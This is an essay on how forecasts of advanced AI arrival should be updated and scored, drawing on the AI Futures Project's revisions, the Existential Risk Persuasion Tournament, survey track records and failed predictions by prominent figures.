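As time passes without an event, the probability that it ever happens can also fall while the probability that it happens soon rises. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied searches and waits that may never succeed, such as waiting for a bus. Suppose someone gives advanced AI a 20% chance of never arriving and a 10% chance of arriving in each of the next eight five-year periods. After 20 years without it, the chance that it ever arrives has fallen from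 80% to 67%, but the chance that it arrives in the next five years has risen from 10% to 17%, which gives this person more reason to prepare for it soon.

In a 2011 forum thread, *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, someone asked when people should start lowering their estimates if AI still hasn't arrived. The answer depends on the shape of the probability curve. In the example above, the chance that AI arrives in the next period keeps rising until the last period, while on the lognormal curve the chance that it arrives in the next year peaks after about three years.

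### Expecting to change one's mind

Forecasters can't know in advance what they will learn from test results, company reports and new models. But today's probability for a fixed date should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If that average is higher or lower than today's probability, they already expect, on average, to revise in that direction and should do so now.

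Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 and is waiting for a report that has a 30% chance of raising the figure to 75% and a 70% chance of lowering it to 25%. The forecast is consistent because the expected value after the report is 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 25%, or 40%. The forecaster can still predict that the figure will probably fall, because the 15-point fall is more likely than the 35-point rise.

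The rule applies to probabilities for a fixed date, but not necessarily to medians. On the lognormal curve, there is a 30% chance that the event happens within three years, in which case it happens at year 1.8 on average. There is a 70% chance that it doesn't, and the median then moves to year 7.4. The average of these two dates, weighted by their probabilities, is about year 5.7, while today's median is year 5. A forecaster with this curve should expect their median to move later on average, and can't correct for that by moving it now.

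A forecast can also become wider as time passes without arrival. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should make its forecast less uncertain. The project replied that it should on average, but that uncertainty could grow if timelines came to look longer, because the probability would spread over more years in the right tail. The 80% interval of the lognormal curve, for example, widens from 16.6 years at the start to 18.3 years after three years without arrival.

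Kokotajlo came close to breaking the rule in December 2025. He wrote that he had private information favoring somewhat earlier dates, that he would revisit his forecast in one to three months, and that "I currently expect this update to be towards somewhat shorter timelines". Expecting his median to move could be consistent with the rule. But if the information already made early arrival more likely on average, he should have raised his probability of early arrival at once. By April, he had moved his median for Automated Coder (AC) earlier by about a year and a half.

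### The AI Futures forecasts since 2025

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates more often and more publicly than almost any other group. The table shows medians from its posts, where AGI means Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The AGI dates for April 2026 are calculated from the shift of about 1.5 years that the group reported.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo, AC | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AC | Lifland, AGI |
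|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Not given | 2028 | Not given | 2031 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Late 2029 | December 2030 | Early 2032 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About mid-2029 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | Not given | January 2030 | Not given |

The August update called these changes slight. In November the forecasters moved their dates much earlier, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, and all of them now expected Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a harder milestone than AC, in 2027.

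The lengthening in 2025 came mostly from a better model rather than from events. On an exponential curve, nine uneventful months move the median nine months later, but Kokotajlo's AGI median moved about two and a half years. The December post breaks down a five-year delay in the model's date for a "superhuman coder", a milestone slightly stronger than AC, with Lifland's inputs set to their medians. About two years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it fully automates coding. The old model had a bug in this part and ignored that software improvements get harder to find. Three other factors added about a year each: slower projected growth in chips and staff, the limited supply of chips for experiments, and revised estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow.

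The forecasters were right to fix known mistakes, but the corrected model then assigned a probability of less than 4% to the acceleration they inferred from METR's report in November. Kokotajlo had noticed in December that the model conflicted with his intuition that roughly the events of *AI 2027* would happen, a year or two late. He concluded that his intuition was probably wrong, but it was closer to the November forecast than the model was.

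*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* proposes checking whether a forecast's daily changes are correlated. The forecaster is reacting too slowly if rises tend to follow rises, and too strongly if falls tend to follow rises. The forecast history that the AI Futures Project published in January 2026 shows long runs in one direction. Kokotajlo's AGI median moved earlier four times between 2018 and 2022, from 2070 to 2027, then moved later four times by January 2026. His forecasts moved earlier again in all three 2026 updates. Lifland's moved earlier five times between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031.

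These runs look more like slow reaction than overreaction. Lifland gave one reason for this in 2021, a rule of thumb that people who work on AI safety are biased toward short timelines. But a dozen changes are too few for a firm conclusion, and the latest ones are harder to compare because the forecasts' assumptions about slowdowns changed in August 2026.

Consistency also limits how much a forecaster should expect to move in total. For a yes-or-no question, the squared changes should add up, on average, to *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting probability. Starting from 50%, that is 0.25, enough for 2,500 changes of one percentage point or 25 changes of ten points. A commenter on *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* notes that the changes need not be regular. If a 50% chance of disaster is spread evenly over ten years, the forecast changes by about a tenth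 of a point in a typical week, but jumps to 100% if the disaster happens.

In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. If METR's report had raised that to 80%, the squared change would have been 0.09, which is large compared with the 0.25 expected across all revisions but not suspicious. Three or four such jumps, up and then down again, would be suspicious. The swings since 2025 are therefore mostly a sign that forecasters are responding to evidence. They also fit the width of the forecasts, since someone whose 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050 should expect good evidence to move their median by years.

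A change in a forecast's median may not show the whole revision. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* lowered the chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. It also described a reasonable case for raising the chance of full automation by 2033, since METR's trend had held and looked safer to extend, but concluded that this case did not outweigh the evidence for later dates.

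### Two scoring rules

A good scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The logarithmic score does this by taking the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

score = ln(*p*)

The best possible score is zero. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of −0.61 from reporting 70%, but −0.76 from exaggerating to 90%.

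For dates, *p* is the probability given to the year of arrival, so the score ignores whether the rest of the forecast was close or far away. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes distance into account by comparing the whole cumulative curve with what happened:

CRPS = ∫ (*F(t)* − *A(t)*)² d*t*

Here *A(t)* is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. Lower scores are better. In the table, three imaginary forecasters predict an event that happens in 2029, and the CRPS uses yearly steps.

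| Forecaster | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0% | −1.61 | 0.32 |
| B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 40% | −1.61 | 0.64 |
| C | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | −∞ | 1.00 |

A's cumulative curve was at 40% in 2028, when it should have been 0%, and at 60% in 2029, when it should have been 100%. Both errors are 0.4, and their squares add up to a CRPS of 0.32. A and B have the same log score because both gave 2029 a 20% chance, but B's CRPS is twice as high because B put the rest of its probability further from 2029. C named a single year and missed by one, so its CRPS is one year, but its log score is infinitely bad because it gave 2029 no chance.

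The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) suits timeline forecasts better than scores that give no credit for a near miss, but it needs a cutoff date. CRPS adds up, over time, the squared gap between the probability a forecast gave to the event having happened and whether it had. If a forecaster reserves 10% for "never" and the event happens, that gap is at least 0.1 in every later year, so the penalty grows by at least 0.01 a year forever.

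### Scoring before the event

Neither score is complete until the event happens. Until then, the log score can use only the fact that the event has not happened by today's date, *s*. This gives ln(1 − *F(s)*), the log of the probability that the forecast assigned to a later date.

Forecasts of a later arrival always do better on such interim scores. Suppose one forecaster gives advanced AI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 20% chance of arriving in 2028, while another gives it 2% and 1%. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, they score −0.36 and −0.02, so the second forecaster is ahead. If it then arrives in 2028, their final scores are −1.61 and −4.61, which puts the first forecaster well ahead. Even these final scores would be based on a single event.

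People may also disagree about whether the event has happened. Redwood Research warns that it could take a while to tell from public evidence whether some of the automation in Anthropic's early-2027 prediction has happened, especially if companies don't quickly release their most powerful AIs. SAR has the same problem because it depends on what a company would choose to do internally.

One substitute is to reward agreement with other good forecasters. For its long-run questions, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring, in which people do well by predicting the answers of another skilled group. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) counts this incentive among the forecasts' strengths. But reciprocal scoring can't correct a mistake that the whole group shares. The other substitute is to score the same people on questions that resolve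 sooner.

### The record on short-run questions

The tournament's 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI and other risks. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known outcomes when organizers first checked the forecasts' accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results.

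| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated the results, and superforecasters did worse. The experts' total log score across the four results was 4.2 higher, meaning they assigned the combined outcome about 65 times the probability that superforecasters did. This ratio overstates the evidence that the experts were better forecasters, because better language models contributed to all four results, making them closer to one surprise than to four separate ones.

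Participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. In both groups, neither individuals nor the median forecast beat a program that simply extended the current trend. This supports extrapolation as a starting point, though many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly, which favors this method.

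A forecast made by extrapolation depends on which trend the forecaster chooses. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, while superforecasters expected 3.5 and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute had told them that the record was 1.5 hours. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, which is METR's old trend. The four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo had adopted in April would have given a forecast of over six hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes.

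Todd, whose October 2026 review covers 18 months of forecasts, made the same kind of mistake. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow projections. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% a year before then. Todd also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved one, about 28 years before the date researchers gave in the December 2024 survey.

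Most groups in Todd's review underestimated the pace of AI progress, superforecasters and the public most of all. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and Todd suggests that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. The review is informal, and Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But the underestimates are large, and the tournament's organizers independently found the same pattern.

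The website AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly its own readers, to forecast AI benchmark scores and company revenue for the end of 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. They were too high on a coding test (88% against 81%) and too low on a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). Their largest error was on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They forecast $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but even with the correct one, the threefold growth assumed by the more optimistic among them would have led to a forecast of only about $19 billion.

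*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the *AI 2027* scenario with events and estimated that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so that a year in the scenario took about 18 months. In August the AI Futures Project raised the estimate to 70–90%. The figure depends on the averaging method, since taking the mean over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75% in the first review. An error in the published time-horizon graph also affects the comparison. METR's measurements grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a curve that the model behind *AI 2027* actually produced.

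### Older forecasts

Long-range forecasts made before 2015 are only now becoming checkable. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013, that received 170 replies. The median respondent gave AI that could do most human professions a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. It hadn't arrived by 2022, an outcome to which the median respondent had given a 90% chance. Under the revision rule, with straight lines between the points, its absence alone moves the median only from 2040 to about 2044.

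Muehlhauser (2016) examined what forecasters should learn from the view that AI has been repeatedly over-hyped. The earlier polls that Müller and Bostrom collected don't fit that view well. In a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie published in 1973, only about 18% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of voters thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said machines never would.

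### Failed predictions and small economic effects

Famous people's boldest predictions have done worse. In AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), four of the five settled forecasts had failed by September. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code. The only success was a forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

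The fourth failure was that of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, to 36,024. That increase makes his advice look bad, but it measures employment, not how well AI reads scans.

This record seems to contradict Todd's milder verdict on company leaders, partly because AI Forecast Ledger selects the most prominent predictions and partly because it marks each one right or wrong, so being three months late counts as much as being thirty years late. The agents Altman predicted were late by Todd's standard, but not by decades, since Karpathy thought coding agents had basically started working in December 2025. Musk's prediction was wrong on any ordinary reading.

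AI has also had little measured effect on the wider economy, as forecasters who were too cautious about test scores correctly expected. Todd notes that most forecasters, Todd included, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that there haven't been any. AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

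### From benchmarks to milestones

The best short-run forecasters would be the best guides to when AGI will arrive if accuracy on benchmarks carried over to milestones. Epoch AI used AI Digest's survey to compare the benchmark accuracy of people with shorter and longer timelines. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with longer timelines did very slightly better, a difference that could easily be chance.

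People who make the same benchmark forecast can still disagree about what a high score means. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, whose disagreement is mostly about how well benchmarks track progress toward general AI. Suppose someone with short timelines had given a certain score a 60% chance of being reached, and someone with long timelines had given it 50%. Reaching that score would multiply the odds of the first view relative to the second by only 1.2, however impressive the score was.

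Similarly, participants' short-run accuracy in the tournament had almost no correlation with how likely they thought catastrophes were by 2100. Their long-run answers about AI also look unsettled. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2050, but only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 in a survey soon after the tournament. The second question defined AGI as either cheap AI that could fully replace human labor or an equally profound change. That definition explains the difference only if the superforecasters expected Bostrom to use a much looser one.

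The same question about Bostrom will be a rare test of a milestone forecast in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would affirm by then that AGI exists, and AI experts gave 9%, though only five of them answered. The experts will lead by 2.2 on the log score if he does, and superforecasters will lead by less than 0.1 if he doesn't.

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence for trusting benchmarks. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new insights. AI went from the first to the second within about a year, but proofs are unusually easy to check.

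Coding uplift, which is closer to the AI Futures milestones, has lagged. A critic of *AI 2027* pointed out in comments on the blog Second Thoughts that uplift was at only 17% of the predicted level in the scenario authors' own February grading, and that the 65% figure came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction. Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute most of the shortfall to having since lowered their estimate of early-2025 uplift. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had exceeded the prediction. By September 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion, compared with the $38 billion that *AI 2027* gave its leading company.
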